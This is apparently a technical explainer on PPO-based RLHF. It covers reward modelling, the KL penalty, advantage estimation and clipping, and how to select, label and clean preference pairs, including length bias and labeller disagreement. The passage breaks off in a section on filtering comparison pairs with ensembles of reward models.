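# Practical difficulties of PPO-based RLHF: choosing comparison data, matching the policy and reward models on a limited budget, and tuning PPO

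## What does PPO-based RLHF train, and where do the difficulties arise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its responses. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it is first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. This makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful, since the most likely continuation of a question on a web page may be another question. In the RLHF stage that follows, people compare responses and mark the better one, and engineers train a second model on those choices to score any response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well. The classic form of RLHF uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and first tested on simulated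 robots and Atari games.

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule that picks actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, and each action is a token. The reward model scores the policy's output.

### How the method reached language models

RLHF uses a reward model because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and people are too slow to score the millions of attempts a run can involve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true score. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. A neural network fitted to those choices supplied the reward for everything else. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and about an hour of judgements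 was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. The paper used A2C and TRPO, two older algorithms related to PPO, to train the agents.

Researchers began using PPO for RLHF when they applied RLHF to language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, they made its continuations of fiction more cheerful or more vivid, and labellers preferred these to the original model's continuations more than 85% of the time. For summarization they used 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained larger models to summarize and supervised the labellers much more closely. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter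 model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then widened the task from summaries to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's service. The resulting model was InstructGPT. Labellers preferred output from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to output from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Wolfe writes in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* that language models in the period after ChatGPT almost always went through the same procedure.

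### From a prompt to a reward model

A Reddit post from Stiennon and colleagues' paper illustrates the procedure. A 20-year-old man is nervous about his first date, which is the next day, and asks for tips. He and the girl will cycle for half an hour to the beach, but it won't be warm enough to swim. The policy has to summarize the post in fewer than 48 tokens.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token prediction on examples of the desired behaviour. The summarizer was trained on summaries that posters wrote of their own posts, from a filtered set of about 123,000 posts. InstructGPT was trained on demonstrations from hired labellers, covering about 13,000 prompts. For the beach post, the supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters produced a summary about going on a date with a girl he met a few days ago, and asking what to bring and what to do. The summary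 is accurate, but it leaves out that this is his first date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous.

The next step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Labellers choose between responses instead of scoring them for practical reasons. When Ziegler and colleagues tried scores from 1 to 10, good labellers used the scale differently, scores could bunch around 7 and 8, and they drifted as the policy changed. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time to get more comparisons from each reading of a prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses give 36. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt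 in the same training step fixed the overfitting.

The reward model itself is usually a copy of the SFT model whose last layer, which used to give probabilities for the next token, makes way for one that gives a single number. Training it requires some link between a number for each response and a choice between two of them. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, provides one. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

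$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the labeller really made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

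Suppose a summary mentioning the first date and the bicycles scores 1.5 and the blander one scores 0.5 (these scores are invented). The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. If the labeller chose the fuller summary, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the scores further apart. The gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.27, the probability the model had given to the other outcome. If the labeller chose the blander one, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient has magnitude 0.73 in the opposite direction. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore produces a gradient 2.7 times as large as one that agrees with them. This helps the model correct its mistakes, but it also means a mislabelled pair does more damage than its share of the data would suggest.

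The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so Stiennon and colleagues shift the scale until the human-written summaries average zero. The label doesn't record how much better the winner was, so the reward model has to learn the size of the gap from how often one kind of response beats another across many pairs. The formula also implies that people stop making mistakes once the gap is large enough, which they don't. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random, but the later losses for language models, in the two OpenAI papers on summaries and InstructGPT, have no such term. Disagreement is common. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with 70% accuracy.

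### What PPO does with the score

PPO needs prompts but no further labels; InstructGPT used about 31,000. The policy generates a response to the beach post, which practitioners call a rollout, and the reward model scores it. The score does not go to the optimizer as it stands. A penalty comes off it first:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the response under the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before PPO began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over many responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. If training has made a summary 20 times as likely, the logarithm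 is 3.0, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the summary loses 0.15 points. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model was accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the output degenerated into strings like "easily easily easily".

For this reward there is an exact formula for the best possible policy, which Ziegler and colleagues also give:

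$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Under the optimal policy, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$. Computing this policy directly would require scoring every possible text, so PPO moves the model towards it through training. In Ziegler's sentiment test, PPO was still well short of the optimal policy after 2 million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

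A single score for a whole summary doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. The critic, also called the value model, helps determine this by predicting at every point in the response how much reward is still to come. Its prediction just before token $t$ is written $V(s_t)$. The simplest estimate of that token's quality is the reward that followed minus $V(s_t)$. This difference, called the advantage, is positive if the reward was higher than predicted and negative if it was lower.

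Take the summary that begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", and for brevity treat it as three steps: the date, the cycling, and the rest. Say the critic predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.9 after the mention of the date and 0.8 after the cycling, and the final reward is 1.2 (invented numbers again, with the KL penalty left out). The simple estimate for the first step is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. But that credits the first step with good luck in the third. One could instead look only at how the prediction moved, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is less noisy but wrong whenever the critic is wrong. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, put a dial between the two:

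$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each $\delta$ is the surprise at one step, here 0.4, −0.1 and 0.4. The discount $\gamma$ is 1 in the OpenAI summarization work, so it can be ignored. The first step's advantage is 0.4 with $\lambda = 0$, 0.7 with $\lambda = 1$, and 0.67 with $\lambda = 0.95$. In *Lecture 4* of his course on post-training, Lambert gives 0.95 as the usual value for language models.

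Now the policy can change. Tokens with positive advantage should become likelier and tokens with negative advantage less likely, but a batch of rollouts is expensive, so one would like to take several steps on it, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO keeps track of this with the probability ratio $\rho_t$: the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the response was written. The objective, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is

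$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

where "clip" holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, typically 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 and an advantage of 0.4. Raising its probability to 0.12 brings the ratio to 1.2. At 0.13 the unclipped term would be 0.52, but the clipped one stays at 0.48, and the minimum picks the clipped one, so there is nothing to gain from going further on this batch. If the advantage is −0.4 and the ratio has nevertheless drifted up to 1.3, the minimum picks the unclipped −0.52, and the gradient still pulls the probability back down. The objective ignores a large change when it looks like an improvement and counts it in full when it makes matters worse.

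On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, below zero because training on one task ended up worse than random. These were small networks controlling joints, which are very different from language models, where Lambert lists 0.1 to 0.2 as the usual range. He also notes that with one gradient step per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping does nothing. Clipping and the KL penalty aren't interchangeable, because clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that wrote the current batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from its starting point over the whole run.

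Four models take part in this, all of which have to fit in memory at some point, and PPO trains two of them.

| Model | Where it comes from | What it does during PPO | Trained during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | the SFT model | writes the responses | yes |
| Critic | in both OpenAI papers, a copy of the reward model | predicts the reward still to come, token by token | yes, towards the rewards that followed |
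| Reference model | a frozen copy of the SFT model | gives the probabilities for the KL penalty | no |
| Reward model | the SFT model with a scoring layer, fitted to preference pairs | scores each finished response | no |

After PPO, the summary of the beach post mentions the first date, the cycling, the request for tips and the nerves. This fits the general result that labellers rated summaries from models trained on human feedback higher on every quality they scored, with the largest gain in coverage. The summaries were also longer, and length accounted for about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and its supervised counterpart. Whether that third is an improvement depends on what one wants from a summary.

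### Where PPO is still in use

Three alternatives come up so often that they need a definition. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. It turns the formula for the best policy around, so that the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses, and what remains can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss, which Lambert writes as

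$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

The policy then trains on the preference pairs like any supervised model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) classifies DPO and its descendants as direct alignment algorithms.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's sampling, clipping and reward but drops the critic. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With four responses scoring 1, 0, 0 and 1, the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether the token is good or bad.

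RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) also compares a response with others to the same prompt, but it subtracts only the others' average reward and does not divide the result. In the same example, the advantages are 0.67 and −0.67. RLOO's basic form has no clipping either.

The bigger change since 2024 is the shift to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer, replaces the reward model. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes the shift from preference-based RLHF to RLVR as gradual, and the *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* treats large-scale RLVR as the primary driver of recipes since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek had used GRPO in V3, in December 2024. By V4, in April 2026, the company was distilling more than ten domain experts into one model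 by training that model to match them on its own responses. Lambert and Timbers describe a similar scheme, in two rounds, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, while MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, stays closer to R1.

Training still relies on preferences for judgements that no checker can make. Wolfe's rule of thumb is that RLHF usually uses PPO and RLVR usually uses GRPO, though either optimizer works with either reward. In *GRPO++*, he says RLHF is used mainly to train chat models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls PPO the workhorse behind GPT-4 and Claude, and GRPO the dominant choice for reasoning models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the claim about PPO is better evidence of what large labs used in the past than of what they use today.

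Researchers are still developing critics. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, presented at ICLR 2026, describes the move away from critics as largely pragmatic, because they take a lot of compute to train and often fail on long reasoning. It instead uses several small critics, each trained on its own share of the prompts. *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) also notes renewed work on value models for noisy rewards. BestHub's *Is GRPO Obsolete?*, a secondary source to treat with some caution, reports that GLM-5.2 dropped GRPO and argues that PPO with a critic is coming back into use for long agent tasks, where rewards are late and infrequent.

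### Where errors get in

The supervised stage causes comparatively few problems. The difficulties start with the comparison pairs, which are the reward model's only source of information about what people want. Tuning PPO cannot supply information that the pairs lack. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) conclude from their own runs that the quality of the reward model sets an upper bound on the quality of the policy.

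Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from its supervised models, but the reward model had to score outputs from a policy that PPO kept changing. As the policy moves further from the supervised models, the comparisons become less representative of its outputs, and eventually the score may rise while quality falls. New labels or a larger reward model would help, but both draw on the same budget as the policy.

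PPO itself is also difficult to use. Zheng and colleagues describe repeated failures, sensitivity to settings and the work of coordinating four models. Some failures come from bugs. In one of Ziegler's runs, a code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and didn't discover the problem until the run had finished.

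An error in the pairs is harder to notice, because every later step works as intended. Suppose two summaries of the beach post are equally likely under the reference model, one a good paraphrase and the other a copy of the post's opening sentences. Careful readers would choose the paraphrase 70% of the time. Hurried labellers, who have found that copied sentences are never false, choose the copy 60% of the time. A reward model that fits the hurried labels perfectly gives the copy a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points, and it will look accurate when tested on further labels from the same people. The formula for the best policy multiplies that lead by $1/\beta$ in the exponent, so when $\beta$ is small, a modest majority in the labels becomes near-certainty in the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or 58 to 1 in favour of copying. The careful readers' labels would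 have led to odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 in favour of the paraphrase.

Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem. Their summarizer copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively, and liked a baseline that repeats the first three sentences even more than the summarizer. The researchers had told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, which does keep a summary accurate. When they checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 of their summarizer's made only claims that the post supported, compared with 8 of the supervised model's. The labels were therefore partly justified, but accuracy alone hardly explains why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people wrote. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for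 copying because it was quick.

How strongly such a flaw affects the policy also depends on the model PPO starts from. When the same team started from a supervised model instead of the raw language model, the policy copied 6% and 30% of its sentences. The labellers still preferred the policy that copied more, by 80% to 20% on the Reddit posts.

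## What makes two responses worth comparing?

A reward model can learn only the distinctions that its preference pairs contain. In the beach post example, if labellers choose between a good summary and gibberish, the reward model learns to avoid gibberish, but not whether a summary should mention the bicycles. If they choose between two paraphrases that differ by a comma, they are close to guessing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that pairs with an obviously bad response may teach only coarse preferences, while very similar pairs make labels noisy and expensive.

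### The information in one label

Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in score between two responses. Under Bradley–Terry, a labeller picks the better one with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. If the reward model already has the gap right, the loss gradient has size $1-p$ when the better response wins and $p$ when it loses. The average squared gradient is therefore

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p) = \sigma(\Delta)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

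Statisticians call this the Fisher information of the label. The higher it is, the more precisely a given number of labels determines the gap. It is 0.25 at $\Delta = 0$, 0.105 at $\Delta = 2$ and 0.007 at $\Delta = 5$, so about 38 labels at a gap of 5 provide as much information as one label on an evenly matched pair.

Wrong labels also do the most damage when the gap is wide. At $\Delta = 5$, a correct label produces a gradient of 0.007 and a wrong one a gradient of 0.993, about 148 times as large. A gap of 5 corresponds to about one wrong choice in 150. If labellers click the wrong button one time in twenty, training reduces the gap until $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.95$, at $\Delta \approx 2.9$.

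Real preferences follow the formula fairly well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured how often the reward model for an early Anthropic chat assistant agreed with crowdworkers at each score gap $\Delta$. For a model trained only on helpfulness data, the agreement rate was close to $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$.

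An even pair isn't automatically the best choice, though. Two identical responses have a gap of 0 and teach nothing. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, supply the missing factor. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer adds them up with learned weights. What a label reveals about those weights is $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference in features. In the simplest case there is one feature with a true weight of 1, and the difference in that feature equals $\Delta$:

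| Gap $\Delta$ | Labellers who pick the better response | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

The last column peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of labellers would choose the better response. So the best pairs have a difference that most people notice but a few miss. Shen, Sun and Ton liken a pair with an overly wide gap to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

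Researchers tested eight ways of choosing pairs on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. One rule picked pairs whose predicted outcome was closest to 50–50, and another picked those with the widest predicted gaps. The rule they recommend, D-optimal design, maximizes the determinant of the summed information, which favours batches whose pairs differ in many ways. It ranked new responses more accurately than the alternatives and gave steadier results, especially when they chose small batches and retrained often. But existing reward models supplied all the labels, so the experiment can't show how tired or hurried people would handle the harder pairs.

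Choosing pairs deliberately can also backfire when the labeller is a biased language model. Suppose it overrates bullet points in answers about code and underrates them in letters, so that the two errors cancel across the whole pool. If the selection rule picks mostly code questions, the errors no longer cancel. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) analyses this effect and argues that the selection rule should account for the judge's errors.

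### How often labellers agree

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of 320 sampled pairs. Bai and colleagues had chosen the crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, without checking their labels. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a second group, whom Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test, did so 77% of the time.

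The Bradley–Terry model predicts some of this disagreement. If each labeller prefers the higher-reward response with probability $p$, two labellers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If every pair had the same gap and labellers made no other errors, 73% agreement would mean $p = 0.84$ and a gap of 1.7, and 63% would mean a gap of 1.1. Real datasets mix easy pairs with nearly tied ones, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that typical gaps are smaller than the ideal of 2.4.

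Labellers agree less often when the two responses are more similar. Stiennon and colleagues, labelling summaries themselves, agreed about 80% of the time when one summary was human-written and the other came from a supervised model, but only about 65% of the time when both came from the same PPO-trained policy. Reward models are also less accurate on similar pairs. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked annotators at Meta to grade how much better the preferred response was. Their helpfulness model predicted the preferred response for 80.7% of pairs graded "significantly better", 67.5% graded "better", 60.9% graded "slightly better" and 54.7% graded "negligibly better / unsure".

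The theory favours fairly close pairs, but people label those least reliably. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels on even pairs are random, the information drops from 0.25 to $0.25(1-\varepsilon)^2$. With half the labels random, it is 0.0625, which is still nine times the information in a perfectly labelled pair with a gap of 5. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, and reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but the models still ranked most pairs correctly.

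Unlike those random flips, human mistakes are often systematic. A labeller who can't tell which of two responses is better may fall back on a quick rule, as Ziegler's labellers apparently did when they favoured copied sentences. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred responses containing links that didn't work. Because such errors consistently favour the same kind of response, collecting more labels reinforces them in the reward model instead of averaging them out.

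### Ties and differences of taste

For some pairs, neither response is better. Bai and colleagues left out ties and the weakest preferences. Touvron and colleagues kept them and added a margin $m$ to the loss, which became $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$. The margin is larger when annotators reported a clearer preference, which pushes the two scores further apart. It improved accuracy mainly on pairs that were already easy to separate.

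Leaving ties out of the comparison data can make the reward gap between two responses look larger than it is. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older extensions of Bradley–Terry that give ties their own probability. In the Rao–Kupper version, a response beats another with probability $\sigma(\Delta - \alpha)$, where $\Delta$ is its lead in reward and $\alpha$ sets how large a lead people need before they notice it. With $\alpha = 1$ and a true gap of 2, the better response wins 73% of the time, loses 5% and ties 22%. If a team throws the ties away, the better response wins 94% of the remaining comparisons, and fitting ordinary Bradley–Terry to them gives a gap of 2.7. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses this kind of bias and proposes a correction.

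An even split can also mean that people want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined individual labels in two datasets that had several annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. The researchers sorted disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in a response in 14% and 24%.

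A Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish two groups with opposite tastes from one group that doesn't care, and in practice it doesn't predict even odds for either. On pairs that most MultiPref annotators called a tie, a leading 27-billion-parameter reward model gave the higher-scored response a 76% chance of being preferred, compared with 84% on pairs where annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models separated the two responses' scores about as widely when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every individual label instead of the majority vote.

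*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention or unclear instructions, from disagreement inherent in the task. Better instructions reduce only the noise. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that much of the disagreement about summaries was noise, though some of the increase may have come from people giving way to each other. Open-ended chat requests often lack the source text and written standard that summaries have, and the InstructGPT team told labellers to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

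A more specific prompt can make one response clearly better when the choice would otherwise be a matter of taste. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote prompts that each make one of four responses the right one. For a question about armed robbery, the right response to one version is a precise legal definition, and to another it is an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Current reward models often choose wrongly even with such specific prompts. The best of 24 chose correctly in 70% of pairs and picked the right response from all four 49% of the time.

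### Length, format and source

The preferred response in a pair usually differs from the rejected one in more than quality. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's apparent benefit came from length. They used human judgements of answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack Exchange) and synthetic conversations (RLCD). For each dataset they ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a reward that depended only on length.

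| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after ordinary PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left when comparing similar lengths | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the supervised model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the supervised model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

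The win rates come from language models standing in for human judges, and those models may favour long answers too, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while picking the longest of eight supervised responses gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training for length evidently changed more than length, and Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the policy towards more descriptive answers.

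The labels modestly favoured longer responses, but the reward models favoured them strongly. Among responses to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72. During training, the reward models gave similar scores to both responses in most pairs. When they were confident, whether right or wrong, they mostly favoured the longer response.

Attempts to remove the cue had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset so that longer and shorter responses won equally often by any given margin. On Stack Exchange, this removed the correlation, and the resulting policy beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time with much shorter answers. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so a model of that size may have been able to learn little else from those labels. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67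 to 0.62. They also added pairs in which the losing response answered a different prompt. This roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without hurting accuracy, but the RLCD policy trained this way did worse than ordinary PPO.

Labels can also reflect how the responses were generated. RLCD produced winners and losers with different instructions, for example by asking for unhelpful output to get the loser. Any habit that the instructions produce then predicts the label, whether or not it matters to a reader. That may be why balancing length alone changed so little. Headings can predict the label in the same way if one model writes most of the winners and uses headings often.

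*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gives the reward model such cues explicitly, adding length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt as separate inputs. On Anthropic's data, the models' ROC-AUC for distinguishing preferred from rejected responses rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. Separate inputs make the cues easier to inspect but don't remove them. If the labels favour length for bad reasons, a model that predicts those labels better will share the bias.

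### How teams produce the pairs

Drawing both responses from the same model avoids cues about which source wrote each one, but tends to produce more similar responses. Most teams mix same-model pairs with pairs from different sources. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for choosing pairs. The two largest groups in their final dataset were 12,779 comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one supervised model, and 11,346 between two summaries from that same model. Touvron and colleagues drew each pair from two variants of their model and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. They also collected new pairs every week to keep up with the changing policy.

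Greater contrast between two responses doesn't always help. Shen, Sharma and Qin found that Anthropic's pairs were much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, a dataset that language models generated and ranked. Training on the less similar pairs often improved a 350-million-parameter reward model, but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

Another common method is to generate $N$ responses, take the best as the winner, and use the worst or a random one as the loser. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In their simplest version, the loser is a fresh sample from the same model and the judge never makes a mistake. If no single response is very likely, the learned gap between a response that beats a share $F$ of samples and one that beats a share $F'$ is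 about

$$(N-1)\ln\frac{F}{F'}$$

The gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is then 0.6 for $N=2$, 1.8 for $N=4$ and 8.8 for $N=16$. The better response scores higher each time, but the size of the gap depends on $N$ as well as on the responses. Unless the team rescales the scores, a KL penalty that works for one value of $N$ will be too weak or too strong for another.

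A reward model learns more easily from a small number of pairs when the two responses in each pair differ widely in quality. But as $N$ grows, best-against-worst pairs increasingly compare the very top with the very bottom, leaving few comparisons between middling responses. In a synthetic test by Pukdee and colleagues, large $N$ gave higher accuracy with few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N=8$. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, and small $N$ eventually matched large $N$ but never exceeded it. Best-against-worst pairs worked better than best-against-random pairs when pairs were scarce, and about equally well when they were plentiful.

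Pukdee and colleagues conclude that teams should use a large $N$ when labels are the bottleneck and a small $N$ when generation is. The advice to use a large $N$ is doubtful for human labellers. They count $\log_2 N$ comparisons to find the best of $N$ responses, or four for $N=16$. But four is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which needs 15 matches. At 15 comparisons per pair, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ would take 30,720 human comparisons, almost four times as many as the 8,192 pairs they matched. The advice makes more sense if people can pick a winner at a glance, as with images, or if a reward model picks it.

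They also recommend generating responses that fall between the ones the reward model must tell apart. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A team with a fixed labelling budget can spread its comparisons over many prompts or rank several responses to each of fewer prompts. Touvron and colleagues chose a single pair per prompt to get the widest range of prompts, while the InstructGPT team had labellers rank several responses per prompt.

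The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine responses carry less information than 36 separate labels, and they cover only one prompt. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking holds at most 18.5 bits, about half as much as 36 independent choices. Each response appears in eight of the pairs, which is why shuffling the pairs made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. Processing the whole ranking together also saves computation, since the reward model reads nine responses instead of 72.

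Reading time often determines whether labellers should rank several responses to one prompt or compare single pairs. *Llama 2* reports that prompts in OpenAI's summarization data average 336 tokens and responses 35. Ranking nine summaries of one post therefore means reading about 650 tokens, as much as 1.6 separate pairs with a new post each time, so ranking suits long prompts with short responses. In WebGPT, where prompts average 48 tokens and responses 189, ranking nine responses takes as much reading as 4.1 separate pairs. Labellers also have to keep nine long answers in mind, which makes single pairs a better choice for short questions with long answers.

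Asking several people about the same pair is a third way to spend the budget. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair, to cover more comparisons. The Fisher information also supports this choice, because labels on three different pairs can inform the reward model about three differences in features instead of one.

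## Which comparison pairs should be removed, relabelled or given less weight?

A team that collects one label per pair can't spot errors by comparing labels, and collecting a second label for every pair would double the labelling cost. Researchers therefore use reward models to look for suspect labels, then remove those pairs, reverse their labels or give them less weight in training.

### Sorting pairs with ten reward models

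Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tried this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a public set of about 170,000 comparisons. They trained ten reward models with 7 billion parameters on the same pairs, each in a different random order. Model $m$ gives pair $i$ a score gap, which is positive if the model scores the labeller's choice higher:

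$$d_{i,m} = r_m(x_i, y_w) - r_m(x_i, y_l)$$

The mean of the ten gaps is their estimate of preference strength, and the standard deviation measures how much the models differ.

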